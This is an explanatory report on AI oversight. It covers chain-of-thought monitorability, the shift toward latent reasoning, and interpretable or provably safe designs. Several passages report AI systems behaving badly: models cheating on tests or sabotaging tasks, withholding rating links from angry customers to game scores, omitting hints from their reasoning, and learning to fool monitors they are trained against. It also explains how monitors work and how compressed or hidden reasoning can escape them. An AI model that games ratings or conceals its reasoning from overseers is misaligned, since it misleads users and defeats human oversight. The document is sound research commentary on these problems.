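The argument about reward is persuasive, and the cheating studies support the part of it that applies today. The forecast is much less certain. Developers might discover brain-like learning and still begin with human text, because it contains so much knowledge that would be hard to replace. A system might also acquire something like norms by living among people who reward cooperation, although Byrnes would reply that it would cooperate only as long as it was rewarded. No one can test this yet, because no system that learned from reward alone is anywhere near as generally capable as a language model.

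### Text, simulations and users

On present evidence, abundant human text has probably been good for alignment, at least compared with learning mainly from reward. It also gives developers a starting point they can edit.

Abundant simulated experience is more dangerous than abundant human text. It is most plentiful where a computer can score the results, and training on it rewards any route to a high score. Its supply also grows as fresh text runs short. Developers can switch to it easily because they can add reward training to the models and chips they already have. If text is the safer source, this ease of switching is part of the problem, and a stronger lock-in to text would have offered some protection.

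The effect of user data depends on how developers use it. A correction shows what a person wanted, while a rating shows only whether they were pleased. *Echo* proposes training agents on corrections. In a simulated help desk, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instructed each model to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. Some models sent the link less often to angry customers, who would probably have given them a low score.

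## Reasoning in words and reasoning in hidden states

Abundant human text has also led the leading language models to write out their reasoning before answering a hard question, mostly in words that people can follow. This helps people supervise them. Models could instead pass on their intermediate results as lists of numbers, and researchers have built several systems that do. Developers have not yet settled on either design, so they can still choose the more readable one.

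### Why models write out their working

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in a row before producing the next token. A model with 100 layers can do 100 steps. If it writes 1,000 tokens and reads them back as it goes, it can do up to 100,000 steps in a row. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought.

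*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares this text to working memory. While a transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the first layer only as a written token. The model must therefore write out some intermediate results for any calculation that needs more steps than it has layers.

This does not guarantee that people can understand the text. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this rarely happens because pretraining leaves models with a strong tendency to use language as people do. Textbooks, forums and homework sites are full of worked solutions, and a model that can predict them can also write them. But the tendency can weaken, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after training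 on reward alone, often mixed languages in a single chain of thought.

### The same sum in words and in vectors

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 8 pencils and divides the rest equally among 4 jars. A model can work out in two ways how many pencils go into each jar.

| Step | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | (0.41, −1.72, 0.08, …) |
| 2 | 36 − 8 = 28 | (−0.93, 0.27, 1.15, …) |
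| 3 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | (0.66, 0.02, −0.58, …) |
| Answer | 7 | 7 |

The numbers in the last column are invented, and a real list would have thousands of entries. Such a list is called a vector, or a hidden state when it comes from inside a network. Both methods start with the last layer's hidden state. To write a word, the model converts this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and reads it back in. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains how Coconut, a system from 2024, skips the conversion and feeds the vector back in as the next input. Reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of words is called latent reasoning.

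A vector can hold much more information than a word. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000. A vector can also keep several possibilities open where writing would force the model to pick one. But if the model gets the first step wrong and arrives at 38, a reader can find the mistake in the written version, whereas with vectors the reader sees only a final answer of 7.5.

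### How developers could lose readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by 41 authors including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends that developers use automated monitors to read the chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour. When models cheat or sabotage a task, their reasoning often shows it. Sometimes this is because the task is too hard to do without writing, and sometimes only because the model tends to write its reasoning out. That tendency is less dependable, because a later model may not have it.

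Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile and describe several ways to lose it. More reinforcement learning could make the written reasoning less like ordinary language. Developers could reward the reasoning itself for being short or looking harmless, which would teach a model to leave things out. Rewarding only the final answer for looking good may have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. A new architecture could also remove the need to write out reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well monitors can use the reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

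A chain of thought is not a complete record of how a model reached its answer. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, when a hint influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect what the model does, which is possible even with an incomplete account if it reveals, for example, a plan to cheat.

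### What the measurements show

OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring monitorability* tests monitorability with 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, researchers change something in the task and check whether the reasoning reveals how the change affected the model. In the second, the monitor has to work out which of several possible solutions the model used. In the third, the monitor has to detect a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

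The score multiplies the share of cases the monitor correctly flags by the share it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the cheating and clears 80 percent of the honest runs scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Most leading models did fairly well, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then had not noticeably reduced monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a summary of the research, concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

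Google DeepMind's method, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), takes fewer resources. A language model grades each chain of thought on whether a person could follow it and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored highly on both. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about how to reason. This makes them less likely to be able to hide anything in their reasoning.

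Six months later the results were worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comparing Astra with its predecessor. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's own tests.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning, as a time horizon | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
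| Followed instructions about how to reason (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Followed such instructions in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

A time horizon measures the difficulty of problems by how long people need to solve them. The increase in the first row is more than eightfold, although AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found that it was more compressed than before and contained more unclear phrases. OpenAI concluded that monitoring only a model's reasoning can now miss some misbehaviour, and that monitoring its actions as well is considerably more reliable.

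### Why monitorability is falling

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

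OpenAI's fuller study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models which predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improve this ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with pretraining and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

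The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether general progress explains the whole decline. It gives 5 to 9 minutes as the expected time horizon for Astra without written reasoning, and suggests that something else in the training or architecture contributed. If so, the decline may be easier to reverse. Abundant text taught models to reason in language people can read, but if OpenAI is right, the better models learn from that text, the less reasoning they need to write down.

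### Designs for latent reasoning

Shibo Hao and colleagues first trained Coconut on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors, a few at a time. On school maths problems, it got 34 percent right, compared with 43 percent for a model that wrote its steps out, but it used about a third as many steps. On a logic task that required searching through many possibilities, it scored 97 percent, compared with 78 percent for written reasoning.

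Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, do their extra computation before each token instead. They run the same group of layers several times, so a block of 10 layers repeated 20 times gives 200 steps. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion weights. Repeating its layers improved its performance on reasoning tasks and let it use as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. Looping saves memory because the repeated layers share weights, but the model still has to do the extra calculations.

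*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning in mathematics above 1 billion weights, and that the gap widened with size. Its own system, LOTUS, closed the gap at 3 billion weights. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) also reports that its system is about as accurate as a model fine-tuned on written reasoning. The system repeatedly refines a fixed set of vectors all at once, which substantially shortens the reasoning phase. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) compares three more systems, including its own, FLaRe.

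| System | Accuracy relative to written reasoning | Speed relative to written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 94% | 2.0 times, whole answer |
| PCCoT | 91% | 3.9 times, whole answer |
| FLaRe | 97% | 3.9 times, whole answer |
| LOTUS, steps as formulas | About equal | 2.5 times, reasoning phase only |
| LOTUS, steps in sentences | About equal | 6.9 times, reasoning phase only |

These results do not show which method is better at equal compute, because they measure time on models of the same size, and a system can save time by doing more calculations in parallel. A fair test would let the written version use any compute the latent version saves, for example to run a larger model or try each problem several times. It would also include models trained to keep their written reasoning brief. The difference between LOTUS's two results suggests that much of the saving comes from leaving out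 wordy sentences, which a model can also do when it reasons in writing.

The tests are also small. Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many weights as the largest LOTUS model in the table. FLaRe's lead over KaVa, an earlier latent method, shrank from 6.9 percentage points at half a billion weights to 2.6 at one billion and roughly zero at three billion. Existing methods typically use only about 10 latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), while leading models may write many thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Nobody has publicly shown that latent reasoning can replace written reasoning of that length.

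### Has a leading model made the switch?

No leading model is known to reason mainly in hidden states, but OpenAI's Astra has moved a little in that direction. At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says the reported design resembles the one by Geiping and colleagues.

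Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that depth is how far a model can get before it has to write something down, so a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth should still have to write out much of its reasoning. Some of the researchers who had been most alarmed were relieved. Kahn, in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026), reports that others worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

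OpenAI has made the most detailed promises. According to Pachocki, it tries not to supervise the reasoning process, and it hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model partly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it look good. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. The system card adds that, unless the company finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, it will not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit", which the card does not specify.

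Even developers who intend to follow a rule against grading models' reasoning can easily break it by accident. OpenAI once discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning during training, investigated, and concluded that the effect was probably small. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident had raised. *Astra is hard to monitor* mentions a similar accident at Anthropic.

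Staff from rival companies signed Korbak's paper as individuals, so it does not bind their employers. Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by the time of the Astra report, said he would love the leading laboratories to commit to never training an unmonitorable model. His colleague Joshua Achiam disagreed, arguing that readable reasoning was always too fragile to build a safety strategy on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called readable reasoning the best current tool for safety and said that losing it would be a tragedy. Achiam may well be right about the long run, which is a reason to develop other tools while models still reason in readable text.

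### What would make hidden reasoning pay

Latent reasoning appeals to companies because it could save time and money. Suppose a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and 1,000 tokens of answer, all at the same speed. If latent reasoning made the reasoning 6.9 times faster, as in the better LOTUS result, the whole job would be about 4.3 times faster. With the 2.5-fold gain, it would be about 2.2 times faster. Either speedup would be worth a lot of money to a company whose agents run all day, provided accuracy held up in full-size models.

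One obstacle to reasoning in hidden states is that it is harder to train. In a system like Coconut, each vector depends on the one before, so training has to compute them in order, as with older recurrent networks. Reinforcement learning is also simpler with words, because the model assigns a probability to each token it could choose, and training can raise or lower that probability. A model reasoning in vectors has no such list of options, although designers can add some form of randomness.

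Reasoning in words has another advantage, which is that people have published countless worked solutions in words and none as vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how both Coconut and CODI learn by replacing or compressing written reasoning. But latent models can sometimes learn without it. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes small latent models trained on symbolic puzzles without any intermediate steps, one of which learned to search for the answer by reusing results from one step in the next. Looped models can also learn from ordinary text. The supply of written examples therefore gives readable reasoning a head start, but developers can use the same examples to train models that reason in hidden states instead.

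In Arthur's model, a company that switched entirely to vectors would give up a large bonus, including its monitors and an easy way to find out why an agent failed. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. A company that adds a few loops gives up much less, because it keeps its text, its chips and a mostly readable chain of thought. Geiping and colleagues rarely used as many as 64 loops in training, but their model could use that many afterwards. A developer could therefore increase the depth gradually, without giving up a lot at once.

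Weaker oversight also creates an externality, because people outside the company would bear part of the risk. Each company that adopted latent reasoning would also improve the methods and software for the next. But a company that cannot tell what its agents are doing may be unable to use them for important work, so weaker oversight could hurt the company too.

### How hard it would be to return

Lost monitorability may be recoverable in models that still reason in words. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring because of compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic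 documents. The paper's conclusion leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

Developers can also use more computing power to get more readable reasoning. In December 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. The extra cost is an alignment tax that a company can measure and decide to pay.

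Going back from fully latent reasoning would be harder. The human text would still exist, so developers could train a model to write again, but it might lose whatever it had learned to do only in vectors. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects groups of agents would also start to communicate in vectors, and returning to natural language would then mean giving up a great deal. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate the hidden reasoning into text. Somebody would still have to check that the translation was accurate and complete.

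It is therefore much easier to act before the switch. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a fairly simple quantity to watch, the number of steps a system can do in a row without passing through readable language. Anyone who knows the design and how the developer intends to use it can work out this depth before training begins. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies report it, including for internal prototypes. For this part of the problem, depth would give regulators a measure almost as simple as a car's carbon dioxide emissions. Companies would also have to report what their models can do without a chain of thought, because depth does not capture everything. Astra's ability to reason without writing rose far more than a doubling of depth would suggest.

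## AI systems designed to be understood or proved safe

A chain of thought shows only what a model writes down, while the calculations behind the words stay hidden in its weights. Some researchers want to build systems whose calculations people can follow, or whose behaviour they can prove safe. The conjecture that abundant data locks in harder-to-align approaches assumes that a better alternative exists, and such a system would be one if it could match a language model at a reasonable price.

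### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument that a model can be understandable without being less accurate. In "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead" (2019), she objected to the habit of training an opaque model and then adding a simpler one to explain it. The explanation cannot be completely right, because if it were, it could replace the opaque model.

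Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues analysed records from Broward County, Florida, with an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. The resulting list is about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

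Rudin reports that this is common when data come in tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Many different models then fit the data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be readable. But the court records are also very noisy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right only about 65 percent of the time, and that a formula using just age and previous convictions did as well. Most of what decides whether someone is arrested again is not in the table, so a complicated model can be little more accurate than a simple one.

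Language is different on both counts, because a single token means little and larger models have kept getting better at predicting text. Rudin's group extended the approach to pictures with a program that identifies birds by comparing parts of the image with parts of known examples. It came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, but it still used an ordinary network to process the picture first. Her argument is a good reason to use readable rules in courts and banks, but it doesn't show that a readable language model is possible.

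### A transformer with most of its connections removed

OpenAI has made the most direct attempt to build a model designed to be understood. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which is the same as removing those connections.

A transformer passes a vector between layers, and researchers call each position in that vector a channel. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that can each read from 1,000 channels. An ordinary network, which researchers call dense, uses all one million connections, so it can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons that also do other things. If the network can keep only one connection in 1,000, each neuron has one on average, and the network has to represent each concept in only a few places.

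Training starts with a dense network. After each adjustment of the weights, the program sets all but the largest in every matrix to zero. The share it keeps shrinks as training goes on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. To find out how a finished model does a particular task, Gao and colleagues remove as many of its parts as they can without hurting its performance on that task. They remove a part by freezing it at its average value, so it no longer responds to the text. They call the remaining parts a circuit.

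One circuit handles quotation marks. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. An early neuron gives a positive number for either kind of quotation mark.
2. A second neuron gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
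3. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first number as its key, so it looks back to the opening mark, and the second number as its value, so it copies the sign.
4. A positive result makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one makes it write a single mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close a very long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Using the circuit to predict a failure before seeing it is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

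Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Hooker's hardware lottery explains part of this gap, since graphics processors are good at multiplying full tables and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help, but they doubt that sparse networks will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

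They would like to build a readable model as capable as GPT-3. If training GPT-3 cost about $12 million in 2020, a sparse equivalent at the same prices would have cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. Training has become much cheaper since, but the resulting model would still be years out of date.

It is also unclear whether larger sparse models would stay readable. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits to study by hand because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. One of the three, which tracks what type of data a variable holds, was only partly readable. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of the surviving weights individually, far more than in dense models.

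A cheaper use of the method is to train a sparse model as a translation of a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this on a small scale. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest building sparse translations only for important behaviour such as deception. A company would then keep using its dense model and pay for the extra computing as a research expense.

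### A language model that works through named concepts

Another approach leaves the network dense but makes it base its predictions on a list of concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the idea in 2020 under the name "concept bottleneck". One of their networks took an X-ray of a knee, estimated features that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and predicted the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagreed about the bone spurs could correct that estimate and get a new prediction.

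Steerling-8B, which the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026, is among the largest language models of this kind. It has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. As in other language models, its main network turns the text into a vector. Another layer scores the vector on about 33,000 concepts that had labels in the training data and about 100,000 that the model learned without labels. Each concept raises or lowers the score of each possible next token, and an extra channel carries information that the concepts don't capture.

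The model adds these contributions to get each token's score. For example, with invented numbers, the token "dose" might get 2.0 from the concept "medicine", 0.5 from "measurement" and 0.3 from the extra channel, for a total of 2.8. A developer could then cut the score to 0.8 by switching off "medicine", without retraining the model. Guide Labs reports that the concepts supply more than 84 percent of the total contribution to the model's predictions.

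The company also reports that its model performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests the alignment tax is small, but the other models differ in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Isolating it would require an otherwise identical model trained on the same text without the concept layer.

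The bigger weakness is that the list explains only the last step. It does not show how the rest of the system, still an ordinary network with billions of weights, detects "medicine". About three quarters of the concepts also started without a human label. Even the existing labels may be incomplete, because researchers working on images have found that such networks can encode extra information in the exact size of a concept's score. A concept such as "chemical weapons" is useful for blocking a topic, but a plan to deceive somebody could consist entirely of harmless concepts.

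If these problems turn out to be manageable, lock-in should not keep developers from adopting Steerling-8B's approach. The model learns from ordinary text and runs on ordinary chips, much like the state-space hybrids that several companies adopted within a year or two.

### Whether ordinary neurons are readable after all

Both designs are based on the assumption that people cannot read an ordinary network directly, and for years most specialists agreed. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) concluded from cases like this that individual neurons are not natural units for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

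Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the overlapping numbers into a longer list of separate features. The conversion loses a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

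Nick Cammarata helped establish the idea of superposition while at OpenAI, but in October 2026 he largely rejected it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the unexplained part amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

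Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. One neuron he followed through training first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as one job that grew branches, but a stricter judge might count two.

His work on images is more directly relevant to the conjecture. He found that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. He then added architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep networks learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In this case, making networks work better also made them easier to interpret, so there was no alignment tax.

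In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then studied a newer Alibaba model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the part of the network they studied, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated functions.

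*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for text on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, but it adds the name "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

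Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that circuits made of ordinary neurons need no more parts than circuits made of an autoencoder's features. So several groups now agree that the neurons of ordinary networks are more readable than specialists had thought. This weakens the conjecture's claim that methods that need a lot of data produce especially opaque systems.

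It doesn't refute the claim, because understanding single neurons is only part of understanding a model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 percent test to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each of these neurons had a clear label, no person could follow how they work together, and larger models would make this harder.

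According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that it is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The results also come from models anyone can download. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for architectures those companies keep secret.

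*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found in practical tests that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Nanda's team explained its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic will soon need tools to examine their internal workings.

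### The price in computing power

The disadvantages of these methods are easier to compare if each is converted into computing power. A 2020 OpenAI study found that loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. By this rule of thumb, the 2.9 percent higher loss in Tigges and colleagues' result corresponds to 1.029²⁰, or about 1.8, times less computing power. Later formulas would give a somewhat bigger gap, so this is only a rough figure.

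| Method | Equivalent reduction in computing power | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rules for tables | Often about none | Court records and similar data |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times | Small models of Python code |
| Sparse autoencoder in one layer | More than 10 or 100 times | Language models of 2024 |
| Concept layer | Apparently small, no clean test | A model with 8 billion weights |
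| Keeping only the strongest neurons | About 1.8 times | A model with 35 billion weights |

The weight-sparse figure would add to the cost of every model a company trained and every answer it sold, and no company facing competitors would accept that voluntarily. Customers lose nothing when a company studies a model using autoencoders or its strongest neurons, because the company can still sell the full version, much as reactor builders kept light water and added passive cooling. The figures for those two methods measure how much of the model's ability the simplified version leaves out, and the missing part could include a dangerous behavior.

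### Estimating the chance of harm

Some researchers want a trustworthy estimate of how likely a network is to do something terrible, rather than a way to make every part of it readable. Ordinary testing is bad at providing this because a failure that happens once in a million uses will usually take about a million tests to show up, and it may depend on situations that nobody thinks to test.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where Hilton works, wants to calculate such probabilities from the network's internals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. Researchers would record structure in the network as it forms during training and use that record to estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically. They would then train the network to lower the estimate. In principle, this could work even if no test had produced the failure. It is still a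 plan, and its last step carries the same risk as training against a monitor, because the network might learn to make the estimate wrong.

In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025), neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building an AI system that has no goals and takes no actions. One part would suggest theories that could explain the available evidence, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

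Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software update on a hospital's computers, and three theories about the update fit the evidence.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The update is routine | 70% | 0.1% |
| It conflicts with old equipment | 20% | 1% |
| Somebody has tampered with it | 10% | 30% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3.3 percent. If the hospital accepts at most 1 percent, the system blocks the update. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 percent and allowed the update.

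Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, a language model learns to repeat it too. Bengio's system would treat each page as evidence that somebody wrote those words, and would consider possible explanations for why they did. The claim might be true, for example, or people might have copied each other. The system would learn from the same abundant text without adopting the habits and goals of the people who wrote it. It also wouldn't pick up the kindness that Byrnes thinks models absorb from text, but kindness matters less in a system that never acts.

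In most real cases there are far too many theories to list. Bengio's group has developed networks called GFlowNets, which learn to generate theories in proportion to their probability. GFlowNets have worked on small problems, such as finding which of a few variables cause which others. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that a system can calculate an upper limit on the risk by relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In the hospital example, the system would use 30 percent. Such a cautious rule could also block a lot of harmless work.

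To build the system, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that started in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. The published case for the design is still mainly theoretical, and no experiment has shown that it works at a scale near that of a leading language model.

The oldest objection to this kind of system is commercial. "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, argued that systems which act will beat systems which only advise, because they are more useful and learn from the results of their actions. Users could also turn an adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out its answers. Bengio replies to the commercial objection that companies could keep their agents and use Scientist AI to approve or block what they do. If each check took as much computing as the agent's own work, running costs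 would double. That is far cheaper than a weight-sparse model, but it leaves out the cost of developing the checker.

The technical objection seems more serious. The approximation has to be accurate for rare and unfamiliar events, which provide the least evidence to learn from. An agent that tries many plans may also find one whose danger the checker underestimates. And somebody still has to define harm, which is easier to do when the case involves a hospital's computers than when it involves a political campaign.

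### Proving that a system is safe

A more ambitious approach is to prove that an AI system is safe. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describe three components of this approach. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right. Where full proof is impossible, the verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.

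An automatic train brake shows how the parts fit together. In the world model, the train travels at no more than 30 metres per second, and its brakes respond within one second and then slow it by at least 0.8 metres per second every second. The specification is that the train must never pass a red signal. The controller starts braking 600 metres before a red signal.

In the worst case, the train covers 30 metres before the brakes respond and 30² ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 562.5 metres while braking. The total is 592.5 metres, so the controller is safe. The proof covers every speed and braking force that the world model allows, which no number of test runs could do. But if wet leaves on the rails cut the braking to 0.5 m/s², the train needs 930 metres and passes the signal. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a world model that wrongly ruled out braking this weak.

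This approach can work without anyone understanding the AI system itself. An opaque network could propose a plan together with a proof, and a small, simple program could check the proof before the plan is carried out. AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs since 2024, which helps with the verifier but much less with the other two components.

Proving properties of a neural network directly is harder. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 neurons. The language model Qwen3-32B has about 5,000 times as many, and the difficulty of a proof can grow exponentially with network size.

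Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme under Dalrymple that aimed at specific uses such as managing power grids. That commitment and LawZero's initial donations total about $105 million, roughly a tenth of what Silver's company raised in one round to pursue learning from reward. Because these ideas have received so little funding, their lack of large-scale results is weak evidence against them.

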